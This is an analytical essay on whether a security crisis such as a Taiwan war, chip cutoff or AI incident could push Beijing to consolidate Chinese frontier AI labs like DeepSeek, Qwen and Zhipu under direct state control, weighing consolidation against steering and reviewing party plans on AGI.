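# How a security crisis could lead China to bring frontier AI under direct state control

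## What direct state control of frontier AI would mean in China

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI models. In China, the labs that train them are private or mostly private companies. The state approves their public products, pressures them in other ways and has begun to decide what technology they may send abroad, but it does not run their research. A security crisis might change that. China's leaders could merge the labs' work into a single programme under their own direction if American chips stopped arriving altogether, a war began over Taiwan, a model caused a disaster, or an American lab pulled far ahead. It is unclear which of these shocks would be enough, or how likely any of them is to have that effect.

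Direct state control would matter outside China too. Several Chinese labs want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. One programme with all the country's best chips might get there sooner than a dozen rivals sharing them, or later if the best engineers left. It would almost certainly work in more secrecy. Chinese labs now publish many of their strongest models as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chinese open-weight models made up 17.1 percent of global model downloads in a study cited in *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin 2026), an essay on competition among Chinese AI firms. A programme with military uses would have little reason to keep publishing its models. Sixteen Chinese companies announced their own safety commitments around the time DeepSeek released its R1 model in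 early 2025, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025). In a state programme, officials would write the safety rules instead, and outsiders could hardly check whether anyone followed them.

### The labs and their owners

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, is the lab best known abroad. It grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and at first took no outside money, but by June 2026 it was negotiating with a state-backed fund.

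Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, trains the Qwen models and is listed in New York and Hong Kong. Baidu and Tencent are also listed and train their own models. ByteDance, which created TikTok, makes the Doubao models and is privately held.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up funded by venture capital and larger technology companies, makes the Kimi models. Zhipu, a spin-off from Tsinghua University that uses the name Z.ai abroad, makes the GLM models. Zhipu and Shanghai-based MiniMax both went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Most of these efforts took their present shape after two shocks in late 2022, which Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues describe in *Beyond DeepSeek*. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November.

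China's AI companies compete hard. When ByteDance cut the price of Doubao by 99 percent in May 2024, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days, and Lin describes firms offering millions to lure away one another's researchers. In October 2026, The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reported that three more big companies, from other parts of the technology industry, had started training large language models from scratch. A unified programme would have to put all these rivals' staff on one team, and nothing in the market is pushing them to combine.

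### The bodies that could act

Only the top of the Communist Party could order such a merger. The Politburo, about two dozen senior leaders, and its smaller Standing Committee under Xi Jinping decide questions of this size. The Central Science and Technology Commission ranks below them. The leadership created this party body in 2023 to direct science policy from above the ministries. It would be a natural choice to run a unified programme, but it publishes very little, so this is a guess based on its position in the hierarchy.

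The ministries share the rest, and Singer and Sheehan trace how the lead has moved between them. The Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated the 2017 national AI plan. From 2020 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, took over with rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. After ChatGPT, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, gained influence. It was the second of seven agencies to sign the 2023 rules on generative AI, and the order of signatures is one measure of influence. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the AI industry, and the Ministry of Commerce handles export controls.

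The Ministry of State Security is China's civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service. Its minister, Chen Yixin, wants a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks set up quickly, China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported in September. The People's Liberation Army answers to the Central Military Commission, a party body that Xi chairs, not to a government ministry. No ministry has authority over the labs, the chips and the army together. A ministry could tighten its own rules after a shock, but combining control of all three would take a decision from the leadership.

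### Four levels of control

State control can run from a registration requirement to a takeover. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats seizing a company as the far end of a range, and argues that it is more precise to ask who has custody of a model, authority over its release, access to it and the final say. Dividing this range into four levels makes it easier to tell how far a measure goes.

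| Level | What the state does | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Requires registration, security reviews and compliance with content rules | Everything else |
| Steering | Shapes staff travel, investors, chip supply and priorities | Its own research |
| Custody | Decides who may use or release a model, and may hold its weights | How to build the model |
| Consolidation | Pools labs, staff and chips in one programme under state direction | Very little, whoever owns the shares |

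The Chinese state routinely supervises AI companies. They must file generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration before offering them to the public, and Singer and Sheehan count 238 filings in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. The agency also audits how models answer politically sensitive questions. But it does not always get the rules it proposes. Its draft rules of April 2023 would have required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. Scholars and companies, including Baidu, objected, and the version published that July was much softer.

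DeepSeek is the usual example of steering. Officials in Zhejiang, its home province, reportedly screen investors before they can meet the company's managers and have told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff, some of whom have handed in their passports. These accounts come from the press, not official notices. Even if they are entirely accurate, they describe a state that controls access to DeepSeek's researchers, while the company decides what they work on.

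The clearest case of custody so far comes from the United States. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the American lab Anthropic, according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm. Anthropic still owned the models, but for a few weeks the government decided which customers could use them. A Shenzhen trade bulletin of July 6, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), lists the order's revocation.

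China came close to state custody of AI models in October 2026, when the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy models containing restricted technology abroad, though foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. Certain transfers required registration from the day of the announcement. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), which cited an account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The draft would also ban some exports outright. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists the core technology of large models trained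 on key sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence. The Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing had not stopped the outflow of AI technology but was making clear that it could.

All of this concerns the border, and the draft does not settle who inside China may use a model or when a lab may launch one there. ChinaTalk's fictional scenario *China's Mythos Moment* describes what domestic custody might look like. In it, Zhipu postpones the launch of its next model to test it further, finds out only then what the model can do, and takes the problem to the Cyberspace Administration. Government ministries and large state companies, such as the electricity operator State Grid, then use the model first to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

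Chinese AI has no example of consolidation. The standard historical example is the Manhattan Project, in which the US Army directed the development of the atomic bomb during the Second World War. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, and the University of California managed the laboratory at Los Alamos, but neither organisation changed owners. In a Chinese equivalent, people from DeepSeek, Qwen and Moonshot would work on the same training runs, using pooled chips, towards goals set by a party commission.

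The Manhattan Project also shows that direct state control does not require nationalisation, the transfer of a company's ownership to the state. The Army decided the purpose of DuPont's work at Hanford, but DuPont's shareholders still owned the company. State ownership can also leave a company to direct its own AI work. The Chinese state owns both China Mobile and China Telecom, yet each develops its own AI models in competition with the other. Beijing could likewise buy all of Zhipu without changing its research plan.

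The Cairo Review expects formal expropriation to come last in China, if it comes. Officials who want a lab's cooperation can tighten its licences, ration its computing power, pair it with a state enterprise or issue instructions, all without changing who owns it. A takeover would also put at risk what made the labs useful, chiefly engineers who could work elsewhere. This argument is persuasive about ownership but less reassuring about control, since officials could use the same measures to bring a lab most of the way to consolidation without announcing it.

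### Military-civil fusion and the whole-nation system

Two Chinese policies often lead foreign observers to conclude that the labs are already state projects. One is military-civil fusion, the sharing of technology, people and facilities between civilian and military bodies. It replaced civil-military integration, a looser policy that put the two sectors side by side without fully joining them. CSIS's *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration* finds the first authoritative reference to fusion in the report that Hu Jintao, then China's leader, gave to the 2007 party congress. Under Xi, the Central Military Commission made fusion official military strategy in 2015, and the party set up a central commission for it in January 2017. The policy extends well beyond weapons research to logistics, personnel and mobilisation for war, according to The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil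 Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*.

Sources disagree about how deeply military-civil fusion reaches into China's AI labs. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of companies that it believes support the Chinese military, according to *中国における米国企業に対する両用品目の輸出禁止、政府調達禁止* (2026), a bulletin from the Japanese trade-control body CISTEC. China's foreign ministry called the list discriminatory. According to the Cairo Review, there is no evidence that Chinese labs have been deeply involved in the military-industrial complex, in contrast to Anthropic, whose engineers work inside the US National Security Agency. Lin's view is that fusion affects some firms deeply and others barely at all. The Chinese army can download an open-weight model without asking the lab that made it, so military use of a model is poor evidence that the military controls the lab.

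The older whole-nation system (*juguo tizhi*) concentrates state, research and company resources on one strategic goal. Chinese writers apply the term to the nuclear and satellite programmes of the Mao era and to the training of Olympic athletes. In 2019 the party's Central Committee called for a "new" whole-nation system for key technologies, one suited to a market economy. For AI, this has mostly meant that the state builds things companies then use. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) sums this up with the official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. The state plans power stations and data centres together, sends computing work to western provinces where electricity is cheap, uses procurement to guarantee some demand for Huawei's chips and shifts university quotas towards computer science. In October 2026 it added a national data company (China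 Daily, *New data group to boost digital economy, AI*, 2026) to develop data resources, without absorbing the labs.

A unified project would need one chain of command, one budget and one research plan. Military-civil fusion moves technology between the military and civilian sectors but leaves many separate institutions working in each. The whole-nation system could in principle produce a unified project, as it did in the Mao era, but AI funding currently goes to competing firms. According to Lin, more than thirty provincial governments back their own favoured firms. Anhui province's AI plan gives competition with other regions as its motive and does not mention national security.

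### State-backed AGI research today

China has state-backed AGI projects but no publicly known unified state project. The Beijing city government and the science ministry backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which dates from 2020. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has documented a joint effort that Huawei, a local development zone and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences started in Wuhan in 2021 to reach AGI through AI agents that learn from their surroundings. Neither the Beijing institute nor the Wuhan project absorbed the commercial labs.

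Analysts differ on how centralised China's pursuit of AGI is. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* describes AGI as a top-priority project within an increasingly centralised party planning system. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* notes that the current Five-Year Plan names AGI separately from general-purpose large models, but describes a bottom-up movement rather than a Manhattan Project. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a government can make a goal a high priority and still fund several institutions to pursue it in different ways, which is what the known projects look like.

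A small secret programme, staffed from military institutes and supplied with a modest share of the country's chips, could exist without leaving much trace. A secret merger of the leading labs is much less plausible, because they are still publicly releasing rival models and undercutting one another's prices.

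## How a security crisis could lead to a takeover, and the case against

A security crisis could give China's leaders several reasons to take over frontier AI. They would feel less safe and would need reliable access to the best models. They would also have more reason to doubt the companies that own those models, and would probably have fewer chips available. Each of these changes would make tighter control look more worthwhile, though they favour different levels of it.

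### How a crisis changes the calculation

In ordinary times, China's leaders weigh control of the labs against growth, exports and the goodwill of engineers. If they think the country's survival is at stake, they will accept losses they would otherwise refuse. They will also take over decisions that ministries normally handle, which they would have to do to merge the labs. A greater sense of threat therefore makes every level of state control feasible without favouring any one of them.

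A state that needs reliable access to a model has a reason to take custody of its weights. An intelligence service that uses a model to find flaws in foreign software has a problem if the lab withdraws, changes or publishes it. The state can solve that by taking a copy of the weights and deciding who else may have one. Copying weights costs almost nothing and the lab keeps its own copy, so the state can do this without controlling the lab's research. But the copy goes out of date within months, and a state that depends on the next model has a reason to keep the lab working well.

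Distrust of the owners pushes in a similar direction. A lab's founders answer to investors and customers, some of them abroad, and officials can tolerate that as long as everyone's interests roughly coincide. In a crisis, officials may worry that the founders will hold back their best work, leak it or leave with it. They could respond with measures ranging from vetting staff to replacing managers. Distrust is also the only one of the four changes that gives the state much reason to want the lab's shares.

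The strongest argument for consolidation is that chips are scarce and two labs cannot use the same chip at once. If ten labs each held a tenth of the country's AI chips and trained their own models, the largest training run would use only a tenth of the country's chips. Pooling them would allow a run ten times as large without making or smuggling another chip. Access to the ten smaller models would not give the state a model trained at that scale. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the big companies need many of their chips to serve customers, the chips sit in different data centres, and Huawei's run on different software from Nvidia's, as Yu notes.

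A security crisis might not lead to a takeover. It would also make speed more valuable, and leaders may decide that the quickest way to better models is to give the labs more money and leave them alone. They would take over the labs only if they believed that a state programme would do at least as well as the companies. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk doubts that Xi believes this. He thinks the crackdown on technology companies at the start of the decade taught Xi not to rely on the state for such breakthroughs.

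### Five conditions for harder measures

In his June 2026 Cairo Review essay on nationalising AI labs, Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, lists five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures. He does not say which measure each condition would lead to, but the four changes suggest an answer in each case.

**An indispensable lab that resists.** The state might come to depend on a lab that refused its guidance, especially on military, security or "social governance" uses, the official term for policing and managing society. In the closest real case, Anthropic refused in early 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon pushed back. A Chinese founder is very unlikely to refuse so publicly, and would more likely delay or publish a model that the army wanted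 to keep to itself.

In this case, trust and access would change but the supply of chips would not. Beijing would probably take custody of that lab's models and, if the founders still refused to cooperate, replace them or buy the company. It would have little reason to merge the other labs, because they would be its alternative suppliers. The condition is also hard to meet while several Chinese labs produce models of similar quality, because the state can take its business to another lab.

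**A grave safety or political incident.** Triolo's examples include a model that enables a serious cyberattack or helps someone make a biological weapon, large-scale social unrest, and the spread of sensitive information beyond regulators' reach. Afterward, leaders would fear Chinese models and care less about improving them quickly. They would want to decide what labs may release, which points to stricter supervision and then state custody, with government tests before every launch.

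In one of ChinaTalk's fictional scenarios, Zhipu publishes the weights of a model that turns out to be very good at finding software flaws, and nobody can recall it because anyone may already have downloaded it. The authorities leave that model alone and start licensing later ones, with checks on hacking ability as well as political content. Consolidation would help here only by reducing the number of places where someone could build a dangerous model, which seems a small gain for such a large upheaval.

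**War or sanctions.** Triolo groups together a Taiwan crisis, a military confrontation with the United States and sanctions on computing power, but their effects would differ. New sanctions would mainly make chips scarcer. A war over Taiwan would cause all four changes at once, because it would stop the island's chip exports and probably most of China's other imports just as the army's needs grew.

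In a war, the state would probably ration AI chips as it would fuel, and assign engineers to military work. That would be a form of consolidation, but it might not lead to a project to build AGI. A large training programme takes many months to produce a useful model, and a government at war may prefer to use its chips to run existing models for intelligence, logistics and cyber operations. Leaders who expected a long confrontation without fighting would have a better reason to pool chips for training.

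Sanctions short of war would more likely lead the government to extend its existing steering of companies than to take direct control. In Differentiated Understanding's interview *Paul Triolo on Chinese labs makings chips, SMIC, Huawei*, Triolo said the government had probably put heavy pressure on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to put Huawei's orders first. He had also heard of a chip start-up that lost promised production at SMIC when a larger technology company offered more money. If that story is right, SMIC still allocates some production by price, even though advanced chips are already scarce.

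Triolo suggests that the most important condition may be evidence that American or allied labs had reached a dangerous capability while China still depended on private firms whose incentives did not match the state's. Chinese leaders would feel threatened and want the largest possible training run at the same time, and these are the two changes that most favour consolidation. If any condition produced a Chinese Manhattan Project in peacetime, it would probably be this one.

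Leaders would have to notice that the threshold had been crossed, though. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that AGI may emerge gradually and without being noticed. It also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work the way it does in Silicon Valley. Triolo similarly expects self-improving AI to arrive without a single unmistakable event like the first nuclear test. Beijing could more easily respond to a slowly widening American lead by giving existing labs money and chips. Mythos, a partial test of this condition, led officials to talk with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access, which would be a form of custody, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

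The two governments could also frighten each other without any breakthrough. Triolo reports that Chinese analysts see Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and its engineers' work inside the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override national security. American analysts often describe China's labs as effectively nationalised. If each side treats the other's controls as preparation for conflict, each has reason to tighten its own.

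**Loss of control over compute.** Chinese labs might train on clusters abroad, rent foreign cloud services or take foreign capital in ways that Beijing found unacceptable. The state could respond by steering the labs. It could order training back to China, forbid certain cloud contracts and make companies change their shareholders, while the labs kept their own research plans. The side effect of banning the use of chips abroad might matter more, because those chips relieve the shortage at home. Without them, Chinese labs would compete for a smaller supply, which would strengthen the argument for pooling it.

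### Would steering be enough?

Triolo thinks seizure would still be the last resort if one of these conditions held. Besides licences, rationed computing power and direct orders, he expects a deeper party presence inside companies, compulsory government access to models and limits on foreign access. Officials would take over a company only if those tools failed, or if one firm became both central and unmanageable. China's strong powers over business make formal nationalisation less likely, because the state can get most of what it wants without nationalising.

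*Soft Nationalization*, an essay on American AI labs, makes much the same argument. It predicts that Washington will satisfy nearly all its security concerns by combining policy levers and will turn to full nationalisation only as a last resort. If those levers are likely to be enough for Washington, which often has to find legal authority for each step and defend it in court, Beijing's should be enough too.

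But steering works only if officials know what to ask for. The internet regulator's audits of models' political answers show little about whether a model can break into a power grid. One ChinaTalk contributor says the government does not seem to check new models for cyber or biological capabilities. Another notes that everyone with enough expertise to brief the leadership also has a stake in the AI race. A lab could understate what its newest model can do, or overstate it to win support, and officials might not find out until something went wrong.

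Taking over the lab would not solve this quickly, because the new owners would still need the same engineers to explain the model. Placing government testers inside the lab would help more, and the state can do that without a merger.

Steering is also better at stopping companies from doing things than at getting them to make large sacrifices. A regulator can tell Alibaba not to release a model. Telling it to give its chips to a competitor and stop training its own models is a much larger demand, and the regulator would have to make similar demands of every other big lab. Steering looks most likely to fall short on these demands, which are also the ones scarcity would make most urgent.

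ChinaTalk's most restrictive scenario shows how the state might come close to consolidating frontier AI using only tools for steering companies. Officials persuade other developers to sign over computing power in mainland China and Southeast Asia to Zhipu. The internet regulator borrows star researchers from rival labs for "national development consultation", and staff on government work are vetted and hand in their passports. Zhipu gets a lucrative contract and keeps selling consumer products. Much of the country's frontier research ends up serving one programme, though no company changes owner.

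Another weak point is that several agencies share authority, and an official who approves a dangerous model risks more than one who delays it. In the ChinaTalk scenario where ministries get a model first, officials keep evaluating it and release it only after American models have pulled further ahead. Repeated deadlock of this kind could persuade the leadership to put one body in charge, or equally to loosen the rules.

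Triolo's sequence also depends on Beijing having time to try licences, then allocation, then direct orders, and to learn that each has failed. In a war there might not be time, and leaders who already had a plan for pooling chips could go straight to it.

The argument that steering is enough also has a weakness. If every new control counts as more steering, no amount of control would prove it wrong. A fair test is whether companies or the state decide on the next large training run and on who gets the chips for it. As long as companies decide, the state is steering. Triolo is less categorical in conversation than in print. Asked in the Differentiated Understanding interview whether governments would nationalise AI labs, he said he expected "some level of nationalization" and found it hard to see them leaving such capabilities fully in private hands. His example was a possible American government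 stake in OpenAI, which would change the company's ownership but might leave its research alone.

### Theories of threat and control

Mark Zachary Taylor, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, offers a broader reason to expect crises to matter. In his 2016 book *The Politics of Innovation*, he argues that countries innovate more when threats from abroad outweigh rivalries at home, a condition he calls creative insecurity. People who lose out from new technology use politics to block it, and a foreign threat gives leaders a reason to overrule them.

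Taylor (2018) reports in *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?* that countries facing more serious military threats between 1975 and 1995 tended to have higher rates of innovation. He also scores economies from 1, where domestic tensions dominate, to 5, where external threats do. Frequent strikes, high inequality and a recent civil war lower the score, while dependence on imported food and energy and a long history of foreign conflict raise it. Mainland China is not among the 34 economies on his chart. It would be hard to place because its high inequality would lower its score and its large oil imports would raise it.

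Applied to Chinese AI, the theory predicts that an external shock would bring more money and less patience with vested interests, such as provincial governments that protect their favourite firms. It does not predict a merger. Taylor's success stories include Taiwan and South Korea, and he links success to international networks such as study abroad, foreign consultants and joint research. A secret Chinese programme would cut its researchers off from these networks. According to a Georgia Tech notice, a later article by Taylor and Jon Schmid found that security alliances with the United States have a positive effect on innovation. China would have no such alliance in a crisis, and the United States would probably be its opponent.

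Mark Robbins, a doctoral candidate at the University of Toronto when he wrote, disputes Taylor's theory in Queen's Policy Review's *Balancing Innovation in an Uncertain World* (2018). He says that Taylor chose favourable cases, and he names Turkey, North Korea and Iran as exceptions. Turkey faced strong external threats and was stable at home for most of the period, yet it innovated little. Robbins also says that Taylor does not make clear how foreign danger breaks up patronage at home. North Korea may be the most useful example here, because it built nuclear weapons despite innovating little overall. A threatened and highly centralised state can sometimes complete one well-defined project while the rest of its technology stagnates, and patent-based measures of innovation would miss that project.

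Robbins explains the American case by citing the scholar Linda Weiss, who argues that Americans distrust state intervention in the economy but largely exempt the military. Washington can therefore use security to justify interventions that it otherwise could not. Beijing does not need that justification, so a crisis might change Washington's relationship with its labs more than it changes Beijing's relationship with its own. This supports Triolo's side of the argument.

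Washington's actions could still shape Beijing's choice. Taliaferro (2006), in *State building for future wars*, argues that vulnerable states have an incentive to copy leading powers' practices or counter them with their own innovations, though they do not always do so promptly. In 2026, private American labs held classified contracts and gave the government access to their models. If Beijing copied that arrangement, it would get custody. An American Manhattan Project for AI would give Beijing a state-run program to copy instead.

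Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, writes about how Chinese regulators behave once leaders become alarmed. The annotated *China x AI Reference list* (Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) summarises the framework of her 2024 book *High Wire* as hierarchy, volatility and fragility. Agencies hold back while the leadership favours growth. When the leadership signals concern, agencies compete to show zeal. The leadership retreats only later, once the damage becomes obvious.

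The years before the tech crackdown fit the pattern. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era" of Chinese AI policy, a time of heavy investment and minimal regulation. Then, in November 2020, regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and in July 2021 they opened a security review of the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in New York. Both companies suffered badly, but Beijing did not bring either into a state programme. If the crackdown was as far as a swing toward control goes, a swing alone would lead to severe steering of the AI labs but not a takeover.

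Zhang's more recent work describes a calmer state. Zhang (2026), in *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different*, compares the government to the operator of a digital platform, which attracts firms with subsidies, regulates how they deal with one another and makes it hard for them to leave. She reads the state fund's planned investment in DeepSeek as a way to fit the lab's models to Chinese chips, and thinks it naive to see the investment only as support for a national champion. The two accounts are compatible if the state acts like a platform operator in normal times and swings when it is alarmed. Zhang, in *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, also notes that the plan calls for "trigger-based regulation". The phrase suggests rules that take effect only after a defined event, which might make the swings milder.

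The economist Barry Naughton and co-authors, whose work is on the reading list by Wagner and colleagues, describe a long shift in Chinese industrial policy from growth towards security and self-reliance, rather than swings back and forth. On that view, the controls imposed in a crisis would stay in place, and several modest crises could bring the labs as far under state control as one large one.

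### Predictions to check

The two accounts lead to different expectations about things that outsiders can observe, at least in part.

| Evidence | If crises lead to consolidation | If steering is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Plans and emergency laws | One body has power to assign labs' staff and chips | Many agencies have power to license, inspect and instruct separate firms |
| Lab staff | Officials move researchers between companies or into a state programme | Officials vet researchers and limit travel, but employers set their work |
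| State investment | The state gains control of research plans at several labs | The state buys minority stakes and the labs go on competing |
| Chips | Some leading labs stop training so that one programme can train more | The state favours certain buyers, but rival labs keep training |
| Past security crises | Leaders put a single command in charge | Leaders spend more through many institutions |

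If Taylor is right, foreign shocks such as chip controls should bring the labs more resources, while domestic scandals should mainly bring restrictions. If Zhang is right, the harshest measures should come soon after an alarm and ease within a few years. If Naughton is right about a long shift towards security, they would stay in force. Chip controls and Mythos are recent tests of how Beijing reacts to foreign shocks. A war over Taiwan, which would bring about all four changes at once, has no recent equivalent.

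## What party plans and emergency laws say

The Chinese Communist Party's published plans for normal times give AI very high priority but leave companies to build the models, and they mention AGI only briefly. In a war, China's emergency laws would allow officials to take over a lab's chips, assign its engineers to war work and put military orders ahead of its customers' orders, although no article provides for merging the labs into one programme.

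### AGI in official texts

The debate over Beijing's aims is partly about translation. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or general-purpose AI, a system such as a chatbot that handles many tasks instead of one.

The term "general artificial intelligence" appears in the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, in which the State Council, China's cabinet, set out to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A Jamestown Foundation essay quotes one of the plan's research topics, "general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory", but also states that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term by name, so the phrase is unlikely to have been prominent. In an invented debate between a believer and a sceptic, published by ChinaTalk in early 2025, the sceptic says that Beijing's priorities in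 those years were facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation. Beijing's AI "megaproject" spent only about 300 million dollars, divided among dozens of small research projects.

In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo called for the "development of artificial general intelligence" and an innovation ecosystem around it. China's top leaders had not used the term before. Party media usually explain such phrases afterwards, and a People's Daily article a couple of months later contrasted AI built for one job with AI that can do several, adding that general-purpose systems were still at an early stage. The industry ministry then made the term a theme of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The target was data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, far fewer than the 100,000 in American companies'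 clusters. Gao Wen, who heads a state laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI, gives ChinaTalk's believer stronger evidence. In February 2025 he wrote in the People's Daily of a transition "from weak AI to strong AI", which seems to refer to more than chatbots.

Xi led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released its R1 model. He told his colleagues to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", in Jamestown Foundation's translation, and called for AI hardware and software that China controls itself. Jamestown Foundation calls this a tacit endorsement of AGI, but the passages it quotes do not mention AGI. One of them calls for an innovation system "led by enterprises".

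Four months later the State Council issued its AI Plus plan, which promotes the use of AI in science, industry, consumption and government, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. The State Council called for large models for scientific research and for "AI-native enterprises", and expected AI to "reshape human production and life patterns". This very large claim concerns the effects of widespread AI use, and it would hold for systems well short of AGI.

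AGI entered the top level of Chinese planning in March 2026, in the 15th Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030. The chapter on computing power, algorithms and data promises support for AI agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI", in EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* counts this as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, which is fair if one sets aside the 2017 research topic. Trivium takes the word "explore" as a sign that Beijing is not yet convinced that making current models bigger is the only route to more general AI.

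An online post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, notes that the AGI clause takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. Its author suspects that the drafters did not understand what they were writing about, but the clause would be just as short if they understood AGI well and doubted that it was close.

Johanna Costigan, a writer who took part in the same Stanford forum on the plan as Zhang, notes that the government's 2026 work report, released alongside the plan, did not mention AGI. She concludes that officials see it as a longer-term goal, worth some research but not urgent enough for a one-year agenda. She also calls the clause the closest the plan comes to AGI, but a box on brain science in the EUCLERA translation sets the task of building "a brain-inspired general intelligence system". Both mentions appear in lists of research directions,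 without a date, a budget or a responsible body. By contrast, the plan sets a target of about 110 gigawatts for nuclear power.

Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 did not raise AGI's standing, and AGI was not among its four proposals. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) encouraged open source, asked for AI that is "always under human control" and offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. He also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, three months before China's commerce ministry proposed its controls on AI exports. The speech is weak evidence about what he wants at home, because he had good reason to stress openness to an audience that included foreign officials.

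Texts for a domestic audience have the same emphasis, though. At a meeting on 30 July 2026, the Politburo called for deeper work on AI Plus, new forms of the "intelligent economy" and better AI governance, according to the business news outlet Yicai. In December the state planning commission reported that AI had reached more than 80 percent of key industries, and named mining, work at height and disaster response as priorities for its next projects (Xinhua, *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application*, 2026). Officials who report progress this way are measuring how widely companies use AI, not how capable the best model is.

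### Is AGI central to Chinese strategy?

In an October 2025 Jamestown Foundation essay, Matthew Johnson accepts that Beijing wants AI in every industry. He argues that wide use and frontier research support each other, because use brings in money and political credit while research gives China general AI that no foreign government can cut off. He sees state computing centres, competitions and technical standards as parts of one state-directed effort, in which companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products.

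His best evidence comes from local government. In May 2023 the city of Beijing issued measures on AGI that proposed pooling computing power across several cloud providers and exploring new paths toward AGI through robots and brain-inspired systems. Three years later the national plan used nearly the same wording about exploring paths, so the city's goal did reach national policy. Shanghai followed in April 2025 with a programme that divided AGI into five research fields. Other local examples are weaker evidence. Inner Mongolia and Anhui held national competitions for "general artificial intelligence innovation application", and Anhui offered subsidies to winners who set up in the province, but the term there seems to mean useful products built on general-purpose models.

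Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke disagreed in The Wire China in the second half of 2025. They found no sign of a Manhattan-type project for AGI, or of a decision by China's leaders to make AGI a national priority or target. They wrote that most of the influential policy advisers see today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They also cited a 2024 reform resolution and an April 2025 law to protect private business as signs that the state was loosening its control over companies. ChinaTalk sided with the sceptic in its own debate for similar reasons, adding that Xi praises the mobilisation behind China's first nuclear weapons and satellite but has not applied that model to AGI.

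The Five-Year Plan, published after both of these pieces, weakens them slightly because it gives AGI a place in national planning. It supports Johnson more on the general importance of AI, which it mentions 52 times, against six in its predecessor, by Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute's count. But several steps in Johnson's argument depend on reading AGI into texts that do not mention it. He describes the aims of AI Plus as "AGI-adjacent" and then concludes that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI" as a benchmark for modernisation. The texts support the claim that Beijing wants Chinese companies at the frontier and would welcome AGI if they achieved it, but not the claim that a state AGI project exists or that the leadership has planned one.

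The plan is much more forceful about chips than about AI models. It invokes the whole-nation system and promises "unconventional measures" for integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI models are not on that list but appear in the next section, among frontier technologies that the state will support. Trivium China found a clue to the meaning of "unconventional" in Study Times, the newspaper of the Central Party School. An article there gave the American and European chips acts as examples of unconventional methods, along with legislation, massive subsidies and local-production requirements. On that reading, the state would spend more and protect domestic industry more, but would not necessarily take companies over.

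The plan devotes an entire chapter to making companies the main decision-makers in innovation. Leading firms that take on state projects are to get more freedom to choose their technical route, their partners and how they distribute the money. Ben Murphy, translation manager at CSET, wrote in the forum on the plan that the previous plan had only a single line to this effect. He attributes the change to a long-standing worry that too many Chinese discoveries happen in state universities and institutes, which have little reason to turn them into products. Officials who share this worry would expect the same problem if AI research moved into a state institute.

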